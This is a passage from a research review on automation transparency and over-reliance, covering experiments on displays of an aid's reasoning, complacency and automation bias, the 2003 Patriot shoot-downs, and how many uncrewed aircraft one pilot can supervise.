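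The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment had much more to gain from such a display. As Tatasciore and colleagues note, the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore a good rule, and some pilots said they followed it. The same rule would have failed with the Recommender, which was still right in 60% of cases when it was only somewhat confident.

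Other results are mixed. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or orange dots, with the help of an aid. People used the aid no better when it expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. Wiczorek and Manzey, however, found benefits from alarms with several levels of urgency. Their participants were doing a second task at the same time, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to check the advice. This may apply to fighter pilots, who nearly always have little time to check advice.

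A warning of low confidence made students more wary to about the same extent whether or not they could see the aid's reasoning. The researchers had also expected the two kinds of information to reinforce each other, because a warning might prompt students to study the graphs, where they could find the error.

### Six experiments pooled

Because a single experiment can give an unusually large or small effect by chance, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used the same or a very similar vehicle task. The analysis gave more weight to more precise results and used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments.

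On average, high transparency increased the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced perceived workload, and raised trust and usability ratings. It also increased the bias towards agreeing. The correct rejection rate did not reliably improve, so the gain in sensitivity again came from the hit rate. The analyses of time, workload, trust and usability drew on fewer than six experiments because some designs did not allow a fair comparison.

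The researchers included two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students, which mainly tested whether people do better when they choose the level of transparency themselves. The aid was right 80% of the time in both experiments, and neither showed a significant overall effect of transparency on sensitivity. Including such results makes the pooled estimate more trustworthy, since researchers often don't publish experiments without significant effects.

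However, the pooled experiments all come from one research group and one family of tasks, so they are better evidence of how reliably the effect appears in those tasks than of whether it would appear in a cockpit. All four earlier experiments in the pool found that transparency improved sensitivity, so the pool cannot include a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on managing several uncrewed vehicles, in which sensitivity fell.

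The effect on correct rejections also varies somewhat around the average. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. If this holds for aircraft, transparency would help supervisors least in catching the errors of the most reliable systems.

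Practice also seems to matter. In the second of the new experiments, students who used the more transparent display in their first 50 missions did no better than those who began with the less transparent one. In the last 50 missions, sensitivity was clearly higher with the more transparent display. Learning to read the graphs apparently takes time, so experiments with brief training may understate how much transparency can help people who use a display every day.

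### What the reviews conclude

Bhaskara's 2017 review covered five early studies. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the most transparent display was not always the best, and in some studies additional information made performance worse. The review concluded that the evidence on how much information to show, and what kind, was "not clear-cut".

A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft covered five experiments. It found emerging evidence that people use transparent automation more accurately, but no consistent improvement with each increase in transparency, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). In one study, the size of participants' pupils suggested a higher workload. A separate review of four models of transparency considered five experiments, two of which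 were also in the first review, and judged the attempts to validate the models largely incomplete or inconclusive.

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, starting with 1,714 articles. They kept 17 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. They grouped these by the participants' tasks.

| Participants' task | Studies | Main findings with more transparency |
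|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions; no change in workload; mixed effects on response time |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance; workload often lower |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear; almost no data on performance |

Three of the studies on proposals found that people became better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. This is more favourable than the pooled analysis, which found a reliable gain only in accepting right ones. However, the pooled analysis estimates the average size of the results, while Van de Merwe and colleagues counted their direction because many studies reported too few statistics to estimate an average.

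Sample sizes in this review ranged from 10 to 176, so a result of "no effect" could mean either that the display did not help or that the experiment was too small to detect a benefit. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, so few could test whether a display improves decisions by improving the operator's understanding, as the SAT model implies.

Some experiments support the claim that transparency improves understanding. Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its future state more accurately when the display included the robot's projections. Adding information about uncertainty gave no further benefit. The participants watched for threats and kept track of the robot but did not have to approve or reject its plans, so the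 experiment could not show whether better understanding would have led to better decisions.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens combined the numerical results of separate studies in a 2023 meta-analysis. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it, along with the reviews by Bhaskara and van de Merwe, as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing decisions or adding to workload. This conclusion needs some caution, because sensitivity fell in the 2021 experiment and Stowers and colleagues found slower responses.

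The reviews disagree less than they appear to, since they largely agree that some information about an agent's reasoning is better than none. Bhaskara mainly doubts that each further addition helps. The favourable averages come from experiments that compare one low level of transparency with one high level, so they do not show whether each addition helps.

### Trained operators

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies. Twelve tested students or members of the public, and only four tested people with experience of the task. Two of those four tested car drivers, and the other two tested airline pilots and licensed nuclear operators.

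In the study by Sadler and colleagues, airline pilots worked as ground operators, diverting aircraft whose original destinations were unavailable. A planning aid recommended diversions, and the pilots checked them less when the aid was more transparent. This may have been efficient, because they had less to look up when the display already showed what they needed. It would be harmful if they stopped checking things the display could not show. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the amount of checking alone, so they also need to know how often pilots accept a bad diversion.

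Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with nuclear plant operators. In the first two, they added information about individual automatic controllers, partly on the displays that operators already used. The operators responded faster to problems, detected more deviations from normal and found the work less complex. In the third, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Transparency did not bring the same benefits, and the operators detected fewer deviations.

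An uncrewed jet that interprets broad directives is more like the agent that ran the whole plant than like a single controller. The favourable results from the first two experiments may therefore not apply to it, even though those experiments tested professionals in realistic simulations.

Experiments with uncrewed aircraft provide more direct evidence. In 2014 and 2015, a group led by T. Chen published experiments in which people monitored several aircraft, steered them around hazards and searched for items of interest. Information about what each aircraft could do, including changes to its flight path, improved situation awareness and reduced workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues also report faster evasive manoeuvres and better search results. These tasks resemble on-the-loop supervision more closely than choosing between two plans, because participants had to notice for themselves when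 to step in.

The review includes two other studies with military aircraft. In one, participants evaluated an agent's proposals for a joint mission by helicopters and uncrewed aircraft, and did so faster when the agent was more transparent. In the other, participants monitored an automated wingman that countered surface-to-air missiles, and reported less mental effort when it communicated its intention to support them and correct their errors. Because they only monitored the wingman, the study provides little evidence of whether they would have stopped it at the right moment.

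Tatasciore and colleagues judge that studies with experts generally support transparency, but they take one of these, a 2024 study of nautical navigation led by van de Merwe, as a warning about decisions that must be made quickly. They add that experts usually supervise automation over time instead of answering isolated proposals one after another.

### From students to pilots

The students in the 2024 experiment were 20 years old on average. They watched a 20-minute presentation, completed 20 practice missions, and then saw further instructions on the displays. Pilots would have far more training and know more about the situations in which a plan might fail. But Riley's comparison of students and pilots suggested that experience can also make people more willing to use automation, so it is unclear whether pilots would catch more of the errors.

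The students also received feedback that pilots rarely get. After every mission, the screen showed whether the Recommender and their own choice had been right, so each student learned of about 50 errors in two hours. A pilot who approves a detour may never find out whether the direct route would have been safe. Without such feedback, people would find it harder to learn which signs in a display indicate a bad plan.

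Errors were also much more common than they should be in an aircraft fit for service. Suppose that an aid is wrong 1% of the time and that people accept and reject its advice at the same rates as in the 2024 experiment. In 10,000 decisions, they would catch about 73 of the 100 errors with high transparency, only one more than with low transparency, but they would needlessly reject about 890 good plans instead of 1,490. In practice, they could well catch fewer errors, since people tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare.

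The students made one decision at a time and had no other task. In related experiments, the researchers tested transparency with a second task and under time pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) explain that these conditions made people use the aid less well, and that transparency did not remove this harm. A busy operator might still do worse without transparency, but designers should not expect a fuller display to make up for a lack of time.

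The Recommender's graphs also showed the calculation that produced the advice, including its mistakes. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about displays whose stated reasons are not the real ones.

Finally, the students could compare the graphs with a map and a list of alerts that showed all the relevant conditions correctly. The missing rain symbol was informative only because they could see the rain elsewhere. A pilot whose only information about the weather ahead came from the uncrewed jet's radar would have nothing to compare the display with.

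## Over-reliance, and why transparency does not always prevent it

Even with the fullest display, the students who chose between uninhabited vehicles accepted more than a quarter of the wrong plans. They could see the aid's calculation, and feedback after every mission showed them that it made mistakes. Psychologists had studied this kind of over-reliance for about twenty years before the SAT model appeared, and their work helps explain why people accept bad advice when the evidence against it is on the screen.

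### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is a problem of attention, in which operators monitor automation less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias affects their decisions, because they use the automation's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. The two often occur together. For example, a pilot who has stopped checking an uncrewed jet's fuel will probably also believe its message that the fuel is sufficient.

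*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, divides the mistakes that result from over-reliance into errors of omission, in which the operator fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows an automated cue that is wrong. If an uncrewed jet drifts towards closed airspace without raising an alert and the pilot doesn't notice, that is an error of omission. If the jet proposes a route through the closed airspace and the pilot approves it without looking at the map, that is an error of commission.

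Errors of commission and omission both count as misuse. Operators in the loop are mainly at risk of errors of commission, because the automation proposes actions to them. Operators on the loop are also at risk of errors of omission, because any action they do not stop goes ahead. Experiments in which an aid always recommends one of two plans can measure only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence on whether transparency would help a pilot notice a problem that the jet has not reported.

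Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, similarly distinguish incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which reveals complacency. They study how people cope with each when the automation first fails after a run of correct operation. Operators can at least examine wrong advice, but when the automation misses a problem, its explanation of its reasoning will probably omit the problem too.

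Complacency is hard to prove from missed faults alone. Suppose a busy pilot looks at an uncrewed jet's engine display once a minute, and each fault shows there for only ten seconds. The pilot will miss about five faults in six. This is complacency only if the faults are common or harmful enough to justify looking more often. Researchers who count missed faults therefore also need a standard for how much monitoring was reasonable.

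### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation, 40 participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

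For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose routine was constant caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants had nothing to do but monitor, they caught nearly all the failures, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

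The participants with the varying routine had the same other tasks, so workload alone does not explain the low detection rate. This shows that closer monitoring was possible, but not that it was worth the attention it took from the other tasks.

Later experiments added aids that give people instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid knew that their instruments were perfectly reliable but the aid was not. They responded to about 59% of the events that the aid failed to report, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time.

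These rates cover only the events in which the aid failed, so they do not measure how much it helped when it was right. They are still striking, because the instrument panel showed the correct answer and the students could have caught the aid's errors without any insight into its reasoning.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. Mosier and her co-authors tested airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that triggered no alert. When a message reported an engine fire but the engine's other indications were normal, every pilot who encountered it shut down the engine. Some later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, although there had been none.

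The false memories are worrying for designers who assume that pilots will cross-check a display. A pilot who remembers a confirming sign that never appeared will sincerely report having checked the advice, so researchers cannot rely on asking pilots whether they use a transparent display.

Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy tested a different kind of aid in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). Pilots and airline dispatchers had to reroute flights around bad weather. One version of the planning tool only let them sketch routes and see the consequences, another also searched for routes that met limits the user set, and a third proposed a route on its own. When the third version proposed a poor route, its users explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose that route than people who had first worked on the problem themselves.

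In this experiment, the users could see the weather and the consequences of each route, which is much of what a transparent display provides. The early recommendation seems to have affected which information they examined and how they interpreted it. A supervisor who sees a recommendation before the reasons for it may use those reasons mainly to justify a choice already made.

### Why people stop checking

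Monitoring takes attention that an operator could use for something else. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, draw on models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the cost of obtaining it. In a simple version of this idea, checking a recommendation is worthwhile if

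e × q × L > C

where e is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, and accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as losing 200 seconds of the pilot's attention. A check is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 200 = 16 seconds, so the pilot should check if it takes 10 seconds. If the aid improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the same check is worth 1.6 seconds, and the pilot can sensibly skip it.

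Some apparent complacency is reasonable. Gegoff and her co-authors note that some theorists consider it adaptive to check automation less when it has a good record. But rare errors still happen, and an operator who reasonably chose not to check will miss them. An air force that wants pilots to catch these errors cannot rely on their good judgment alone.

Operators also have to estimate e from experience. Under a standard rule for updating beliefs, a person who started with no idea of an aid's reliability would put the chance that its next recommendation is wrong at 1 in 12 after ten correct recommendations, and at 1 in 102 after a hundred. These estimates are reasonable if the next case resembles the earlier ones, but they could be far too low if the jet has just met a kind of weather that its software has never handled.

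*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and the German engineering psychologist Dietrich Manzey, gives a fuller account. It explains complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, as results of how people allocate attention. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, as in the 1993 experiments. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not remove complacency, and neither instructions nor ordinary training reliably prevents automation bias.

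In this account, skipping one check encourages an operator to skip the next, because the automation is usually right and the operator usually suffers no harm. Attention can also lapse while the operator is looking at the right place. The review discusses cases in which people looked up the information that contradicted the automation's advice and still followed the advice, so a more visible display would not have helped them.

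The simple calculation doesn't explain everything. In the 1993 experiments, some participants in the constant-reliability group had a routine that missed almost 44% of malfunctions. They had more reason to check than participants whose routine varied in reliability and missed about 28% on average. Yet the constant-reliability group as a whole caught far fewer malfunctions. Perhaps changes in reliability remind people that automation can fail, whereas people get used to a steady failure rate, even a high one.

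### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The board also found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

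The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in its 2005 report on the Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would have produced about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile tracks would have been friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the system identified 99.99% of aircraft correctly would have trusted a missile warning far too much.

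*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that over-reliance on automation has already led to harm ranging from false accusations to deaths. The Patriot cases are relevant here, but the crews' psychology was only one of several causes. The board of inquiry also found that the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working, and that the battery lacked a direct link to its battalion headquarters. The crew therefore had little information or time with which to check the system's classification.

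A display of the system's reasoning might not have saved the Tornado. It might have shown, correctly, that the track's speed and descent matched those of an anti-radiation missile, and a crew trained to trust the system could have taken this as confirmation that the track was a missile. A more useful display would have warned that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could produce the same track.

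### Displays that did not help

Experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a team of robots for one operator, show how a small addition to a display can undo the display's benefit. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, RoboLeader reduced operators' workload and improved their performance in earlier studies, but operators showed automation bias when it had a high degree of autonomy.

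Julia Wright and colleagues then tested whether operators would be less complacent if the agent gave reasons. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while handling several other tasks, in scenarios designed to create a high workload. RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as the "Dense Fog ahead" message described earlier, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour".

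In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but had no information of their own about the alternative. Those who saw only the reason were less complacent and chose routes better than those who saw no reason, without reporting a higher workload. Adding the age of the report cancelled the improvement. Participants who saw both were about as complacent as those who saw no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust in the agent than the group that saw only the reason, which made the best decisions.

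The age of a report should help people judge it. An hour-old report of fog is weak grounds for changing a route, so participants who understood the message had an extra reason to question the recommendation. The researchers suspect that the ambiguous wording caused the result. If so, the experiment shows a risk of giving people unclear information under a high workload, and is not evidence against showing how old information is.

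In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Those who rated themselves as less prone to complacency performed better than the others when the agent gave reasons, with or without the age of the report, but no differently when it gave none. The reasons seemed to harm the performance of complacency-prone participants more than they improved anyone's.

The evidence from personality questionnaires is inconsistent, so an air force that used them to match displays to pilots could give some pilots the wrong one. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that high scorers caught more failures, not fewer, in automation whose reliability stayed constant.

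Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found a worse result when people managed several uncrewed vehicles. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of the study, with more transparency participants were more inclined to agree with the automation, rejected its wrong advice less often and were less able to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

The loss of sensitivity is more serious than the shift towards agreement. Suppose that operators with a basic display accept 80% of right advice and reject 75% of wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.52. If a fuller display only made them readier to agree, so that they accepted 85% of right advice, they would still reject about 68% of wrong advice. If they accepted 85% of right advice but rejected only 60% of wrong advice, their d′ would fall to 1.29, and the display would have made them worse at judging the advice as well as readier to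 accept it. Operators could correct the shift towards agreement by demanding more evidence before they agree, but that would not restore their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Bhaskara's result is unusual, because in the pooled experiments on choosing between two vehicles, sensitivity increased and the correct rejection rate did not change. But an average benefit across similar tasks does not rule out harm in a different task or with a different display.

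### When the aid is usually right

Gegoff and colleagues expected people to reject too much advice from an unreliable aid and accept too much from a reliable one, and they tested whether transparency could prevent both errors. They assigned 193 participants, mostly students, to one of four versions of the Recommender task, with an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable and a display of medium or high transparency. They told participants in advance that the aid was either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", but did not give the exact figure.

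Both displays showed the aid's final scores for the two vehicles. The high-transparency display added the calculation behind them, as in the 2024 experiment. Participants had 60 seconds per mission and had to choose a vehicle and state whether the aid's information was accurate. When the aid's advice was right, the researchers counted a decision as a hit only if both answers were correct.

Higher transparency solved the problem of disuse. Participants using the medium-transparency display had a lower hit rate when the aid was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the high-transparency display. Participants using that display could apparently see that a recommendation was sound even though the aid had a poor record.

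The high-transparency display did not prevent misuse. Among participants who used it, those with the less reliable aid rejected 76% of wrong advice, while those with the more reliable aid rejected only 65%. Participants with the more reliable aid and the medium-transparency display rejected 67%, so the full calculation shown on the high-transparency display brought no benefit.

Tatasciore and her co-authors later described this as evidence that transparency helped participants reject wrong advice from less reliable automation. The original analysis only weakly supports that claim. Transparency had no significant overall effect on correct rejections, and its interaction with reliability was not significant either (p = 0.12). The difference between 76% and 65% was significant, but the reported p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04.

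The experiment also provided little data on how people handle a reliable aid's errors. The aid was 90% reliable, so it gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and in some of those it still recommended the right vehicle. Each participant therefore had fewer than 12 chances to reject a wrong plan. Any study of reliable automation faces this problem, because the automation rarely makes errors.

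Gegoff and her colleagues also review another experiment, in which people supervised a simulated swarm of uncrewed vehicles with an aid that was 70% or 90% reliable. With the more reliable aid, people accepted more advice without verifying it and misused the aid more. Transparency improved their decisions overall, but the improvement did not depend on the aid's reliability, so transparency gave no extra protection with the more reliable aid, where misuse was greater.

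### When the operator is busy

People use the Recommender less well when they have a second task or little time, and transparency does not remove this harm. Two studies by one research group at the University of Western Australia show its effects under these conditions. *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023) had participants choose between vehicles, both while doing an additional task that had no automated help and without one.

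Transparency improved participants' accuracy when they had only the vehicle task. When they also had the second task, it raised their trust, sped up their decisions and made them more inclined to agree. This is close to what one would expect if busy people treat a detailed display as a reason not to check.

In the other study, participants worked under time pressure. They still became more sensitive with greater transparency, mainly because they accepted correct advice more often. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude from these studies and others that participants did not make the best use of the extra information to verify advice.

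A fighter pilot who directs an uncrewed jet must also fly their own aircraft, which is demanding and leaves little time to supervise the jet. Pilots have far more practice than students at dividing their attention, but complacency appears in experts too, specifically when other tasks compete for their attention. Results from people handling several tasks are therefore a better guide to the cockpit than results from students with no other task.

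### Persuasion, effort and misleading detail

A transparent display should encourage checking by making errors easier to find, which raises q in the inequality above, and by reducing the work of finding them, which lowers C. The table uses the earlier figures to show how this can fail.

| Situation | Believed error rate (e) | Share of errors a check reveals (q) | Value of a check | Cost of a check |
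|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 80% | 16 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Reasons make the aid look more competent | 5% | 80% | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A second task makes attention scarcer | 10% | 80% | 16 seconds | 20 seconds |
| An ambiguous detail hides errors | 10% | 40% | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |

The check is worth doing only in the original example. In the other three cases, an operator who skips it is acting sensibly on what he or she believes, although the belief is wrong in the second.

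The idea that reasons persuade people fits the stronger tendency to agree in the pooled experiments and the higher trust among participants who had a second task. It fits less well with the first RoboLeader experiment, in which a plain reason made participants less complacent and less trusting, and with the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which transparency did not raise trust ratings. Persuasion may depend on whether the operator has the time and knowledge to question the reason, because a person who can't evaluate a reason may still be reassured by being given one.

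More evidence supports the idea that people avoid the effort of checking. In the same experiment, participants with the high-transparency display took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, less than a quarter of the time available, so lack of time cannot explain why they accepted wrong advice. They were fastest when the aid was also highly reliable. Even when students could call up the fuller display with a single click, they usually did not.

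But speed alone does not prove that people failed to check, because a display that has already done the arithmetic saves time for careful operators too. Gegoff and her co-authors acknowledge that their data cannot separate participants who did not examine the information from those who examined it but did not understand it. They recommend tracking participants' eyes, or covering the information so that participants must uncover each item to read it.

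Such an experiment would help decide between the explanations. If people who accept a wrong plan never uncovered the missing rain symbol, the problem is the effort needed to find it, and designers should make the symbol easier to find or draw attention to it. If they did uncover it, designers need to find out whether they misunderstood it, discounted it because the rest of the display was convincing, or looked at it without taking it in.

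The best evidence that details can mislead comes from the RoboLeader message, but this was one ambiguous item in one task. Ambiguous wording is also the easiest problem to fix, although clearer wording would not help a pilot who never reads the message. "Fog report is 1 hour old" would leave little room for misunderstanding, and designers can find other ambiguous items by asking pilots to explain what each one means.

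Hobbs and Li recommend "appropriate transparency" for aircraft that take control from their pilots, with explanations balanced so that they neither cause overtrust nor distract the operator. This is a sound aim, but designers can tell whether they have achieved it only by testing the display with wrong advice and counting how much of it operators accept.

### Raising the stakes

If people check an aid's advice according to expected value, they should check more when mistakes cost more. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft and colleagues (2023) tested this by telling participants that wrong choices on high-risk missions would reduce their bonus payments more. Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants checked the aid's advice more often on these missions and rejected more of its incorrect advice.

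The effect did not recur when Tatasciore's group used the same method with 73 students in 2025. Risk did not affect how often the students accepted correct advice, how often they rejected wrong advice, or how long they took. This experiment differed in other ways, including a six-second preview of each mission before the advice appeared. Higher stakes may therefore help under some conditions, but the evidence is too weak for designers to rely on them.

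Accountability is another way to raise the stakes, but Mosier and colleagues found that imposing it on pilots in the experiment had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so a squadron may not produce the same care by telling pilots they will have to answer for their decisions.

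The stakes in combat are already high and a commander would hardly want to raise them, but a display could show the pilot which decisions have the most serious consequences. For example, a proposal that would take the jet near another aircraft could look different from one that would only lengthen its route. This would direct the pilot's limited attention to the decisions where a missed error does the most harm, provided the software can identify them.

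### Withholding the recommendation

If an early recommendation stops people from exploring alternatives, an aid could instead present information and leave the decision to the operator. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this with pilots in an earlier study of in-flight icing, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). A status display showed pilots where ice had formed, and a command display showed them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the command display.

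However, operators also lose the benefit of good recommendations. Suppose that operators who receive only information make the right decision 85% of the time. With a recommendation, they make the right decision 95% of the time when the recommendation is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If mistakes are equally harmful in both cases, giving recommendations produces better results when more than about 82% of them are right. If mistakes after wrong recommendations are ten times as harmful as mistakes after right ones, almost 98% of recommendations have to be right.

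This suggests reserving information-only displays for decisions in which the software is fairly unreliable or its errors are dangerous. They suit a pilot who has time to form a plan better than the pilot of a single-seat fighter. If an uncrewed jet only described the situation, the fighter pilot would still have to do the planning it was supposed to take over.

As a compromise, the display could show the relevant hazards a few seconds before the jet's proposed route. The pilot could begin to form an independent view, as the users of the sketching tool did, and still receive a recommendation. The delay would hold up good proposals as well as bad ones, so it would be unsuitable when a threat is close.

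### Training on failures

People who have only seen an aid succeed have little reason to check it. *Misuse of automated decision aids*, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), reports an experiment on whether experiencing an aid's failures makes people check it more. The 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered occasional wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that these could occur. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but still not all of it.

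This result can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, because training can reduce complacency without eliminating it, and people who check more information can still use it incorrectly. The experiment was also small, and it provides better evidence that experience of failures changes how people monitor than that it stops them from following wrong advice.

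Squadrons could use the same method in simulators, where accepting a bad plan harms nobody. Pilots would need to see different kinds of failure, including some in which the jet's stated reasons look sound, or they might learn to catch only the errors they had practised. The expected-value calculation also suggests that the effect would fade and the training would have to be repeated. A pilot who meets five wrong proposals in training and then approves several hundred good ones in service has good reason to lower the estimated error rate.

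## How much information a supervisor of several aircraft can use

A pilot who spends 20 seconds checking one uncrewed jet's proposal is not watching the other jets. A display that improves decisions about one aircraft could therefore worsen the supervision of four.

At a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force's acquisition office warned of "drowning people in the data" once the service connects its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to pilots. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is still unclear how many aircraft each pilot will manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per fighter.

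Cropsey wants these aircraft to be like phones, complex inside but simple to operate. The comparison is limited because a phone's owner rarely has to judge whether the phone is making a dangerous mistake. His warning is an official's opinion rather than a measurement, but researchers have tried to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control effectively. Researchers who worked with ground robots proposed this estimate:

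fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level.

Suppose each jet can fly for 240 seconds without attention and then needs 60 seconds of the pilot's time. While one jet flies unattended, the pilot can deal with four others, so the fan-out is 240 / 60 + 1 = 5. If a more detailed display takes 20 seconds longer to read, the fan-out falls to 240 / 80 + 1 = 4.

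The extra reading could make up for the time it takes if it helped the pilot give better instructions, because each jet could then go longer without attention. With 80-second interactions, the pilot could still manage five jets if the neglect time rose to 320 seconds. To manage eight, the pilot would need each jet to fly unattended for more than nine minutes.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the pilot never pauses and has nothing else to do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, the pilot in the example could supervise only three jets with the basic display and two with the detailed one. A fighter pilot, who also has an aircraft to fly, might manage fewer.

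### Time spent waiting for the operator

The basic formula also assumes that a jet gets help as soon as it needs it. In practice, it may have to wait because the pilot is busy with another jet or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies this to the same jets, with a neglect time of 240 seconds and invented waiting times.

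| Display | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no waiting | 60 seconds | 0 seconds | 5 |
| Detailed, no waiting | 80 seconds | 0 seconds | 4 |
| Basic, with waiting | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 3 |
| Detailed, with less waiting | 80 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.4 |

By this formula, 20 more seconds of reading are worthwhile if they save more than 20 seconds of waiting. A display that clearly shows which jet needs attention may therefore be more useful than one that explains every jet thoroughly.

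Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, nine of whom had some flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences, using one of four versions of a scheduling aid:

- The manual version showed the schedule as a table.
- The passive version showed it as a timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
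- The "superactive" version showed the timeline and armed and fired weapons automatically, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them accounted for 63% of waiting time when there were few changes of plan and 72% when there were many. Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% with the superactive version, and by up to 67% across the four versions.

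The active version is the most relevant to transparency because it gave operators extra information that should have been useful. But they became preoccupied with the busy periods it predicted and lost track of what was happening. When there were many changes of plan, their aircraft spent significantly longer in queues than the aircraft of operators who used the superactive version. The researchers called this "cognitive saturation". However, only three people used each version, so individual differences could explain much of the result.

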